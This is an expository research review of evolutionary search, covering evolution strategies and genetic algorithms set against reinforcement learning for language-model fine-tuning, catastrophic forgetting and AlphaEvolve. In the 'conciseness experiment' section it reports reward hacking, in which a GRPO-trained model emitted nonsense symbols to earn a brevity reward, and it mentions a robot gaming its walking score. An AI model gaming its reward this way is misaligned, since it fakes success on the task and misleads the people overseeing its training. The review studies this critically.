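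On the needle problem, every string but one scores zero, so the copy always replaces the parent until a copy hits the target. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) notes that this is equivalent to running the algorithm with no selection. The running time comes from a 1999 analysis by Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer, which, according to *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020), replaced a much looser estimate from the year before. At a million trials a second, finding a 100-bit target would take about 60 quadrillion years. A better algorithm would hardly help, because even the best possible one needs $(2^n+1)/2$ trials on average, about a third as many.

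The search space, the algorithm and the answer are the same in all three cases, so the difference in the amount of search must come from the scoring rule. OneMax gives credit for every correct bit, whatever the others are. LeadingOnes gives credit for a correct bit only if all the bits before it are correct, much as a robot may have to stand before a better stride can increase its distance. The needle gives no credit until every bit is correct, like the rule that awards a point only for crossing a line 5 units away.

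Even a small gap in the partial credit makes the search much longer. Suppose that OneMax gives strings with 97, 98 and 99 ones the same score of 97. A formula that Doerr and colleagues cite for such plateaus gives about 260,000 trials, around 200 times as many as without the plateau. The partial credit must also lead towards the goal, which it does not do when fitness is deceptive.

With a teacher who marked each bit right or wrong, all three problems would take two trials, one to get the marks and one to submit the corrected string. Better mutation cannot match that. Doerr and colleagues proved that on OneMax, any algorithm that builds each new string by unbiased mutation of a single earlier one needs about $n\ln n-0.26n$ trials, or roughly 430 for 100 bits. The simple algorithm needs at most three times that many, so it is slow mainly because it has only a total score and mutation to work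 with.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search algorithm is better than another on average over all possible problems. Let $f$ be a table that assigns one of a finite set of scores to every genome in a finite space, and let $d_m$ be the sequence of scores that an algorithm sees in its first $m$ trials, not counting repeats. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

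$$\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a_2),$$

where the sum covers every possible table. Any sensible measure of success based on the scores seen so far therefore has the same average for both algorithms, and one of them can be blind random search.

For example, if four genomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, can each score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible tables of scores. If 11 scores 1, eight tables remain, and 10 scores 1 in four of them. The same is true of 00, so on average across these tables, testing a close relative of the successful genome is no better than testing its opposite.

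Most possible tables are random lists like these, but engineers' problems usually have structure. A small change to a good walker's weights often produces another good walker, and all the scores come from a simulator whose code fits on an ordinary computer. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that the theorem holds for a set of problems exactly when shuffling the scores among the genomes always gives another problem in the set. The set of walking problems fails this test, because a table of shuffled distances would no longer describe a walker.

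The theorem therefore allows evolution to do better than guessing on real problems. The (1+1) EA solves OneMax in about 1,250 trials, while blind guessing would take about $10^{30}$. But the theorem means we can't assume evolution will work on a new goal just because it is a powerful general method. We need some reason to think that, for that goal, good candidates resemble better ones.

### Long tasks and large networks

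Reinforcement learning can face the same shortage of feedback when it receives only a final score. A policy-gradient method makes the agent's actions partly random, then raises the probability of the actions taken in runs that scored well and lowers it for the rest. An evolution strategy instead perturbs the weights once, before the run, and can leave the actions without any randomness. Salimans and colleagues compared the variance of the two gradient estimates for a run of $T$ steps with total score $R$:

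$$\operatorname{Var}[\text{policy gradient}]\approx\operatorname{Var}[R]\;\operatorname{Var}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p(a_t;\theta)\Big],$$

$$\operatorname{Var}[\text{evolution strategy}]\approx\operatorname{Var}[R]\;\operatorname{Var}[\epsilon/\sigma].$$

Here $p(a_t;\theta)$ is the probability of the action taken at step $t$. If the terms of the sum are uncorrelated, its variance grows in proportion to $T$. The walking robot makes 3,000 random choices in its one-minute run, and each is credited with the same total score. The evolution strategy's estimate has no such sum, because the strategy makes only one random choice per run.

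The argument assumes that no single action has much influence on the score and that both methods explore about equally widely. Policy-gradient methods can also reduce their variance by discounting later rewards or by learning a value function, which predicts the total reward still to come from each state. Both remedies can bias the gradient estimate, especially if actions have long-lasting effects or the predictions are poor. Salimans and colleagues conclude that evolution is attractive for long tasks where these remedies fail.

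They also tested whether an evolution strategy learns equally well however often the agent acts, as the argument implies. They trained networks to play the video game Pong, choosing an action on every frame or on every second, third or fourth. The networks learned at about the same rate in all four cases, needing around 100 updates. On simulated robots, the effect of using only final scores varied a great deal. To match what TRPO, the reinforcement-learning method mentioned earlier, had learned in 5 million time steps, the evolution strategy needed about seven times as many steps on a one-legged hopper and eight times as many on a two-legged walker, but 0.3 times as many on a swimmer and 0.6 times as many on a running robot.

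The networks that controlled these robots had only a few thousand weights. The total error in an evolution strategy's estimate grows with the number of weights, though not with the length of the task. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) gives an upper bound on the number of trials that grows as $d^2$ for a search over $d$ parameters, and as $p^2H^4$ for a search over actions, where each action consists of $p$ numbers and the task lasts $H$ steps. If only these terms mattered, the two bounds would be equal at $d=pH^2$. For a robot with 12 motors, that is about 1,200 parameters in a 10-step task and about 108 million in a 3,000-step task.

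The exact crossing points mean little, because these are upper bounds with different constants and different dependence on the accuracy required. But the direction of the comparison is sound. In a one-step task such as recognising a handwritten digit, there is little reason to perturb thousands of weights when the learner could try different answers instead.

### Parameters that do not matter

Evolution strategies have fine-tuned language models with billions of weights using only 30 candidates per generation, although a bound that grows as $d^2$ would make searching that many weights impractical. The difficulty probably depends on the number of directions in which a change affects the score. Salimans and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that predicts one number from a list of inputs. Listing every input twice doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder.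 An evolution strategy behaves exactly as before if the noise and learning rate are halved.

Fine-tuning seems to have few effective dimensions. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) adjusted 200 numbers, which a random projection spread across the hundreds of millions of weights in a language model. The model reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of recognising paraphrases. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite a more recent result in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks with only 13 parameters changed. Both results concern gradient-based training, but they suggest that a random search might need to find good values for only a few numbers.

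Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that a small number of directions, $k$, account for most of the possible improvement. The chance that a random perturbation helps then depends on its components in those $k$ directions, not on the total number of weights. They randomly perturbed models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured how much the best of $N$ candidates improved on the original. The gain levelled off at around 30 to 40 candidates, and larger models did not need more. The levelling off alone is weak evidence, because the best of a sample usually improves more and more slowly as the sample grows. The result for larger models is stronger evidence. Liang and colleagues inferred from these patterns that few directions matter, and did not measure the curvature itself.

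An evolution strategy does not even need to find a better candidate. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, observed long stretches of training in which all 30 perturbed copies scored worse than the parent, but the parent still improved after each update. Their explanation splits the update into a useful part, along the gradient, and noise in all other directions. On a straight slope, with learning rate $\alpha$, their average sizes are

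$$\text{signal}=\alpha,\qquad \text{noise}=\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}.$$

For 7 billion parameters and 30 candidates, the noise is about 15,000 times as large as the signal. The noise lowers the score by roughly $\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\operatorname{tr}Q$, where $\operatorname{tr}Q$ is the sum of the landscape's downward curvature over all directions. Flat directions add nothing to this sum. In the earlier example, the irrelevant parameter $y$ got false credit, but moving it did not change the score because the landscape was flat in that direction.

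The perturbed copies score worse than the parent because they are far enough from it for curvature to lower all their scores. Their ranking still reflects which directions are better, and the update takes a much shorter step. Smaller perturbations produced more copies that beat the parent, but training was slower because small irregularities in the score obscured the differences between directions. A larger population reduces the noise but leaves the signal unchanged, so the gain per update levels off once the noise is too small to matter, at around 30 candidates in Dailey and colleagues' test. They also tried following only the best of the 30 directions, with a step of the usual size. This worked less well than the weighted average, which uses all 30 scores, whereas the choice of a winner carries only 4.9 bits.

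The raw number of parameters still affects how accurately the gradient can be estimated. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proves that when fitness is locally linear, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient for an $m\times n$ weight matrix is $(mn+1)/N$ times the squared length of the true gradient, where $N$ is the number of perturbation directions. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and 30 directions, the typical error is about 750 times the length of the gradient. An accurate estimate would need millions of directions, so if the update helps, it does so despite a very poor estimate.

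The useless movement also accumulates. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, show that its squared length after $T$ updates should be about $\alpha^2Td/N$, as in a random walk. For their 4-billion-parameter model and 100 updates, this gives a distance of about 87. They measured 87.3, compared with 1.0 for a reinforcement-learning method that reached similar accuracy. Directions that are flat for one task may matter for another. After evolutionary training on four tasks in turn, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, whereas reinforcement learning left it slightly higher.

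*Hyper-ES* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that score differences within a small population do not show that the search has found a direction near the best one, and that large drift makes training unstable. It proposes searching a much smaller space that still contains the directions relevant to the task. This is compatible with the other findings, since progress seems to depend more on the effective dimension, and the amount of unrelated change more on the raw number of dimensions.

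However, these models had already learned from vast amounts of text, with an error signal for every word. Gan and Isola suggest that this pretraining helps create the broad region in which random changes do little harm. Dailey and colleagues also saw progress when every altered copy was worse than the original, in an image network that started from random weights, but that network had only 60,000 weights. The small amount of search needed for fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much it would take to evolve a capable mind from nothing.

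### The price of natural evolution

Human evolution is the only known case of evolution producing general intelligence, and researchers have tried to estimate how much computation it would take to repeat it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. Animals with neurons have existed for roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. Cotra assumed that $10^{21}$ of them were alive at any time, and that the average animal's nervous system performed about $10^4$ operations a second, like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. Multiplying these three numbers gives $10^{41}$ operations.

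Each factor could be wrong by a large multiple, and the calculation leaves out the environment. A simulation would also have to compute at least a crude version of the worms' soil, food and bodies. On the other hand, engineers could select for intelligence more directly than natural selection did, shorten the generations and skip traits such as disease resistance.

Evolution on Earth may also have been extraordinarily lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) examined this possibility in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, responding to the argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so too. That argument is subject to an observation selection effect. Only intelligent beings can ask the question, so they will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if this happened on only one suitable planet in a trillion. In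 that case, a rerun might need a trillion attempts, which would raise Cotra's estimate from $10^{41}$ to $10^{53}$ operations.

Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that this effect does not distort. Octopuses and crows evolved sophisticated problem-solving independently of humans, who could have existed without them. This suggests that some of the later steps towards intelligence are not very improbable, but it does not suggest that the earlier steps, which all these animals share, were easy. The timing of evolution's major steps gives some further evidence about how many were improbable. The answer also depends on whether one's own existence favours hypotheses that imply more observers, which is disputed in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument survives largely intact. This supports the feasibility of artificial intelligence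 but does not establish how many attempts a rerun of evolution would need.

Cotra used the $10^{41}$ figure as a conservative estimate and gave it only 10% of the weight in a forecast that combined several methods. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) objected to the whole approach, arguing that engineers would use computation so differently from evolution that the biological total is a poor guide to how much they need. In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, partly because it now seemed more likely that training on short tasks would be enough.

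Later systems support Yudkowsky's objection, at least to Cotra's figure of $10^{41}$ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, or one five-quadrillionth of that figure. But GPT-4 learned mainly by gradient descent on human writing, with a correction for each word it predicted, so the estimate is not evidence that a search using only final scores could match GPT-4 with as little compute.

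## Can evolution train large neural networks from final scores alone?

In 2017, two teams tried training networks this way on video games and simulated walking, starting from random weights. Salimans and colleagues trained networks on 51 Atari games with an evolution strategy that used only the total score from each game played. Compared with A3C, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from points as they arrive, the evolution strategy scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. It used a billion frames of each game, about three times as many as A3C, but needed a similar amount of computation because it didn't trace errors backwards through the network.

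Its main advantage was speed. With 720 processor cores, a game took about an hour to learn, compared with a day for A3C. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, compared with 11 hours on 18. Few algorithms speed up so well with more cores, because the machines usually have to exchange long lists of numbers. Here each machine generated its perturbation from a shared random seed, so it only had to send its score. The others could then recreate the perturbation and compute the update.

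In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such, Madhavan and colleagues at Uber used a plain genetic algorithm without crossover to evolve networks of more than four million weights. They tested it on 13 Atari games. The genetic algorithm got the best result on three games, the evolution strategy on three, DQN (an older reinforcement-learning method) on three, and A3C on four. A run of the genetic algorithm took about an hour on 720 cores or four hours on one desktop computer, whereas DQN needed a week or more. On the humanoid, the genetic algorithm needed about 15 times as much computation as the evolution strategy and still produced a slightly worse walk.

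Such and colleagues also tried random search, which generates random networks and keeps the best. On some games it beat DQN, A3C and the evolution strategy, but it never beat the genetic algorithm. Many random networks must therefore play some Atari games adequately, so a good score on those games is weaker evidence for evolution than it looks.

### Perturbing every weight of a language model

For the next eight years, evolution strategies were mostly limited to networks with a few million weights, far fewer than the billions in language models. In 2023, a method called MeZO fine-tuned whole language models by random perturbation, using two evaluations per update. It saved memory but did not improve on the usual results. A paper by Qiu and colleagues, first released in September 2025, was the first to report strong results on reasoning tasks this way.

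Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 4, 5 and 6 (4 × 6 − 5). In each generation, they made 30 copies of the model and added a little random noise to every weight. Each copy answered the training puzzles, always choosing its most likely next word, so any differences in the copies' answers came from their weights. The researchers gave each response one score and used each copy's average score in the usual update.

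They compared this with PPO and GRPO, the usual reinforcement-learning methods for language models. PPO limits how far each update can change the model, and usually trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO doesn't use a second network. Instead, it samples several answers to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely. Dr. GRPO is a corrected version of GRPO. All three learned from the same kind of final score as the evolution strategy. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, using the best result where GRPO was run in several ways.

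| Model | Before training | PPO | Best GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

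The evolution strategy outperformed the reinforcement-learning methods on all seven models with a single set of hyperparameters, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned them separately for each model. But its lead depends heavily on how well the reinforcement-learning methods were implemented. The first version of the paper compared it only with PPO and a weaker implementation of GRPO, which reached 0.5% on the smallest Qwen model and 32.5% on the 3B model. The February 2026 version added Dr. GRPO and a second implementation of GRPO. These additions cut the lead from 14 points to 1 on the smallest model and from 28 to 17 on the 3B model.

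The first version listed sample efficiency, meaning learning more from fewer trials, among the advantages over reinforcement learning. The later version drops this claim but still claims greater tolerance of delayed rewards, more consistent results across models and runs, and less reward hacking.

The later version also added harder tasks. On five sets of mathematics problems, the evolution strategy was competitive with three published reinforcement-learning models but not clearly better. It raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku. The main results include no reinforcement-learning figures for either task, so they show that the method works on both but not that it works better than reinforcement learning.

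### The conciseness experiment

To test for reward hacking, Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions concisely. The reward depended on the answer's length, not on whether it was right. GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsensical symbols. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this, but only if the penalty was strong enough. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and didn't produce nonsense in any of its runs.

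The evolution strategy also changed the model less than GRPO did for a similar gain in reward. Qiu and colleagues measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer with the same probability. The evolution strategy reached a mean reward of 0.919 with a divergence of 0.81, compared with 0.911 and 1.59 for the best GRPO setting that didn't produce nonsense. Its rewards also varied much less than GRPO's across four runs.

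Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, GRPO chooses each word partly at random, so it will sometimes produce an odd symbol that gets a high reward, and then learn to repeat it. Second, the evolution strategy maximises the average score across its cloud of weight settings, so a trick that works only with very precise weights would add little to that average.

Both explanations are plausible, but they apply only to tricks that stop working when the weights change slightly. A model that answers every question with the same short, wrong word would probably keep doing so after a small change to its weights, so the whole cloud of models around it would score well. The walking robot's trick of somersaulting across the floor could be just as robust. Qiu and colleagues infer from this experiment and earlier work that evolution strategies are inherently less prone to reward hacking, and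 that they may make it easier to train models to behave ethically. These conclusions go too far, because one model learning to be brief is weak evidence for them.

### A million candidates on one processor

Thirty candidates may be enough to adjust a trained model, but Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues wanted far larger populations in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025). The main obstacle was hardware. Graphics processors are fast when many inputs pass through the same weights, because they load the weights once and use them many times. If every candidate has its own weights, the processor spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory.

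Their algorithm, EGGROLL, gives each candidate a much simpler perturbation. For a weight matrix $M$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it draws two thin random matrices, $A$ with $m$ rows and $B$ with $n$ rows, each with only $r$ columns, and uses

$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}AB^{\mathsf T}.$$

The number $r$ is the rank of the perturbation, and is often 1. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-one perturbation takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The processor never has to write out the perturbed matrix, because the output for an input $u$ is

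$$u(M+\sigma E)^{\mathsf T}=uM^{\mathsf T}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}(uB)A^{\mathsf T}.$$

Most of the computation is in the first term, which uses the same $M$ for every candidate. The second term is a correction that differs between candidates but takes little computation. With billion-parameter models and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster, at up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. Each perturbation has rank one, but the update is a weighted sum of many different perturbations, so it can have any rank up to that of the full matrix.

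With this method, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from random weights. All its weights were 8-bit integers, which gradient methods cannot adjust directly because integers cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. The model read text one character at a time, and its fitness was how well it predicted the next character. The team raised the population from 2 to 1,048,576 on a single graphics processor. Estimates of the largest population in the 2017 work range from 1,440 (Sarkar and colleagues) to 10,000 or more (Qiu and colleagues), so the team's largest population was at least a hundred times bigger.

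The model learned much less from the same text with a population of two candidates than with larger populations. With the largest population, it needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent on the same amount of text per step. But the evolved model used about 180 times as many hours of processor time. Neither model was good, since strong language models need less than one bit per byte. The transformer was also trained with plain gradient descent, which suits transformers less well than the optimisers most developers use. The experiment shows that evolution can train a language model from scratch, but only a poor one and with far more computation than gradient descent.

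EGGROLL did better at fine-tuning. On Countdown, it brought a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model to 35%, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. It also raised a 14-billion-parameter version from 13% to 30% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 12 hours on 32 processors, where GRPO would have run out of memory. RWKV-7 helped because it is a recurrent network, which needs little memory for the text it has already read and so leaves room for more candidates. On ordinary transformers, EGGROLL's results were similar to GRPO's.

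### What the low-rank shortcut costs

Sarkar and colleagues proved that EGGROLL's average update approaches the true gradient as networks grow and perturbations shrink fast enough. Their proof does not establish how the update behaves with rank-one perturbations of practical size, which Kaya and Hashemi worked out in September 2026.

They found that a rank-one population estimates its average direction almost as accurately as one with full perturbations. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the expected squared error is only 0.098% larger. But that average direction can itself be wrong, because low-rank perturbations weaken some parts of the gradient more than others. The updates therefore do not necessarily climb any fixed fitness landscape. Kaya and Hashemi constructed an example in which rank-one updates move the search away from a true local peak, while rank-two updates move it toward the peak.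 The distortion disappears if the landscape is exactly quadratic, and shrinks with smaller perturbations or a higher rank.

Rank seems to matter little for language models. In parts of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, EGGROLL's average direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the gradient (1 would mean the same direction) at every rank tested. Rank eight gave no reliable gain over rank one and took 12–25% longer. The size of the perturbation mattered much more, and increasing it fourfold cut the reward by 70–100%.

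Kaya and Hashemi also found a saving. EGGROLL uses mirrored sampling, which takes two tests per direction. Their version, LOO-ROLL, tests each direction once and subtracts the average score of the other candidates:

$$F_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}F_j.$$

It can try twice as many directions with the same number of tests, which halves the squared error of the estimate. In the same training time, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 71% to 79% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 80%. Of 14 such comparisons, 11 showed a significant gain and none showed a significant loss.

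The gains came almost entirely from making more updates. When LOO-ROLL used its savings for more directions per update instead, the estimates were twice as accurate, but the models learned hardly any better, with no clear difference in 13 of the 14 settings. This agrees with the earlier finding that most of the error in an update lies in directions that do not affect the score.

### Does evolution erase earlier abilities?

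Errors in directions irrelevant to one task may still damage other abilities. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady.

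After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left around 95% of the weights practically unchanged, while the evolution strategy changed most of them. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread shifts.

They also repeated the accuracy comparison on four tasks and two models, and GRPO was more accurate in seven of the eight cases. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown, their evolution strategy reached 15.2%, close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues had reported. But their GRPO reached 37.6%, while the best reinforcement-learning result that Qiu and colleagues had reported was 14.9%. The two groups may have used different settings or tests, but a gap that large suggests that Qiu and colleagues compared their method with weak reinforcement-learning baselines, at least on this model.

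In April 2026, Hoy and colleagues compared the two methods on four tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter model. After 300 updates on a single task, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four, for example by 78.6% to 74.5% on Countdown. But when the model learned the tasks one after another, 300 updates on each markedly reduced its accuracy on the earlier ones. Accuracy was more stable with 100 updates per task. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost more accuracy on earlier tasks, even with 100 updates per task. In a single run, its Countdown accuracy fell from 37% to 20% with the evolution strategy as it learned the other three tasks, but rose from 38% to 40% with GRPO.

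Training with the evolution strategy had some good side effects. Learning Countdown and mathematics raised the 4-billion-parameter model's chemistry score from 63% to about 69% before it had any chemistry training. Over the whole sequence, the evolution strategy also improved the model's instruction following by 2.2 points, while GRPO reduced it by 1.3 points. The evolution strategy's losses were in general knowledge.

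Hoy and colleagues also found that the two methods moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions, although the resulting models were about equally accurate. Blends of the two sets of weights in various proportions also worked well, so no region of bad models separated the two solutions. Accuracy on the task rose quickly over a short distance in GRPO's direction, but slowly over a much longer distance in the evolution strategy's direction. The effect of the evolution strategy's direction on unrelated tasks resembled that of a random direction, which fits the earlier finding that most of the movement is a random walk.

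Ba, Zheng and colleagues (August 2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, agree that the weights move much further (41 to 44 times as far in their runs), but dispute that this has to cause forgetting. When they undid the smallest 78% to 93% of the changes, accuracy on the training task stayed about the same. They also found that models trained on larger sets of problems mostly kept their abilities on other tasks. They think Abdi and colleagues' model probably overfitted because it had only 200 training examples.

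Overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Abdi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on the same 200 examples, and it forgot almost nothing. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task and saw no overfitting when they trained on one task at a time, yet they found losses in general knowledge. More varied training data may well help, because changes that harm general reasoning would lower the score more often and selection could act against them. Ba and colleagues' results show that severe forgetting is avoidable, but they changed the data and the tests together, so it is unclear exactly what prevents it. They also warn that some abilities may survive better than others when a model learns one task after another.

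For now, the safest approach is to stop training early. The random walk continues after the score stops improving, so later updates add risk but little benefit.

### More ways to be right

Ba and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy did better than GRPO when the model had many attempts at each question, an advantage that single-attempt accuracy doesn't measure. They used pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ sampled answers is correct. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered an average of 44.1% of questions correctly across six tasks with one attempt and 78.6% with 32 attempts. GRPO raised the first figure to 47.1% but lowered the second to 77.0%, while the evolution strategy raised them to 45.9% and 80.4%. The two methods used about the same amount of computation.

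GRPO makes successful answers more likely, which can crowd out rarer ways of solving a problem. Ba and colleagues attribute the evolution strategy's broader coverage to the variety in its population. Suppose two copies of a model solve a problem with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If each makes one attempt, there is a 91% chance that at least one succeeds. If one model with a 50% success rate, the average of the two, makes both attempts, the chance is only 75%. But training produces a single model, so the variety must carry over into it. Ba and colleagues prove that this can happen under certain conditions, and their evidence that it happens in practice is experimental.

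The gain is modest, and some of it may come from guessing rather than reasoning. Two of the six tasks are multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses more randomly will almost certainly pick the right option at least once in 32 attempts. One of them, GPQA, accounts for nearly half of the Llama model's total gain. However, guessing cannot explain the rise on Countdown from 56.6% to 60.6%. A concurrent study by Hayes and colleagues (2026), which Ba and colleagues cite, reports the same pattern.

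A wider range of answers is useful if something can check them, as a computer can check a sum. If the user sees only one answer, GRPO is usually the better choice. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the evolution strategy lowered average single-answer accuracy from 60.1% to 59.6%. The 2026 comparisons suggest that models learn about equally well from final scores with either method, and that the better method depends on the model, the settings and the measure.

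### Starting from a trained model

Nearly all of these language models could already write, follow instructions and do arithmetic before evolution began. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 31% of Countdown puzzles without any special training. Even the model that solved only 0.2% of the ARC-AGI puzzles could read the question and attempt an answer in the right form. A small change to its weights could therefore turn a nearly correct answer into a correct one. A network with random weights and its 30 perturbed copies would all print random characters and score zero.

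The population sizes are further evidence for this. On GSM8K, Ba and colleagues found that 16 candidates did almost as well as 64 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but clearly worse for one with 0.5 billion. If evolution had to discover the ability itself, more parameters would probably make the search harder. The result is easier to explain if larger pretrained models have more useful changes close to their starting weights.

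EGGROLL's integer language model started from random weights, but human text gave it a graded goal, which a task with a single pass-or-fail result lacks. Its score combined the errors on a hundred or more predictions, each checked against a character that a person had written. The algorithm received only the total, but almost any improvement in prediction would raise it.

The game-playing and walking networks are better evidence that evolution can train a network from scratch. Besides the 2017 results, Sarkar and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on 16 simulated tasks. EGGROLL did better than the older evolution strategy on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two. These networks learned without human examples, but most of the games give points for partial success, and the humanoid's score rose with every bit of forward movement.

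Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies may be a necessary ingredient of superintelligence, because they need no guidance on the intermediate steps. But in their own comparison GRPO also learned from final scores, which counts against evolution strategies being necessary. Saying that they are sufficient would be a much larger claim. The largest networks that Such and colleagues evolved from random weights had about four million parameters, while the models that evolution strategies have since fine-tuned have 7 billion.

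## What changes when language models write the mutations?

In the fine-tuning experiments, evolution started from a pretrained model, but the mutations were still random noise. A language model can also write the mutations. The genome is then usually a computer program, which the model reads and edits much as a programmer would. Selection still depends only on the test scores, but the search tests far fewer hopeless candidates.

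### Edits instead of noise

Random noise suits network weights because a slightly altered network usually behaves much like the original. But changing one character of a program at random often stops it from running. Genetic programming, the older practice of evolving programs, therefore uses handwritten rules for mutation and crossover, such as swapping one complete expression for another. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss important features of the problem. Their Google DeepMind system, also called AlphaEvolve, uses the company's Gemini language models instead.

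The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. In each round, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program, and a few others as inspiration, from its archive of earlier programs and puts them in a prompt with their scores. The language model replies with an edit that lists the lines to replace and their replacements. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, scores the new program and adds it to the archive, which is designed to preserve variety as well as high scores.

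Novikov and colleagues give an example in which the parent is a program that trains an image classifier. The language model suggests a larger network and a penalty on large weights to stop it from memorising its training images. Random mutation could produce both changes, but it would be unlikely to make them together, and the larger network might lower the score without the penalty.

The lower limit of about 430 trials for a 100-bit OneMax problem applies only to unbiased mutation, which favours no position or value over another. A language model's edits are heavily biased towards what has worked in human code. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that this bias must increase the number of trials needed on some other problems, but people want to solve few of those.

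AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with only thousands of samples, so it can use much more computation to test each one. FunSearch needed each test to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, whereas AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) calls the drop in samples remarkable and unexpected. The drop may be partly because AlphaEvolve improves with better language models, while FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones.

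### Matrix multiplication and data centres

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this kind, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, rather than evolving the multiplication method directly. Across 15 mutations, the language models added to this program random noise to help the search explore and a penalty that pushed the numbers in the solution towards whole or half values.

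The evaluation function ran each search program from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications found and the share of starts that reached it. The share matters because the smallest number of multiplications is a whole number, which may not change for many generations. A program that reaches 49 from half its starting points is probably closer to reaching 48 than one that reaches 49 once, and the share lets selection favour it.

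Davis doubts that the new method has much practical value. It uses complex multiplications even if the matrices contain only real numbers, and each complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the 48 multiplications could become as many as 144.

The data-centre result is more useful. Google's scheduler assigns each computing job to one of many machines. If a machine runs out of memory, its remaining processors are stranded, because no further job can use them. AlphaEvolve evolved the formula that ranks the machines. If a job would take a share $c$ of a machine's free processors and a share $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

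$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

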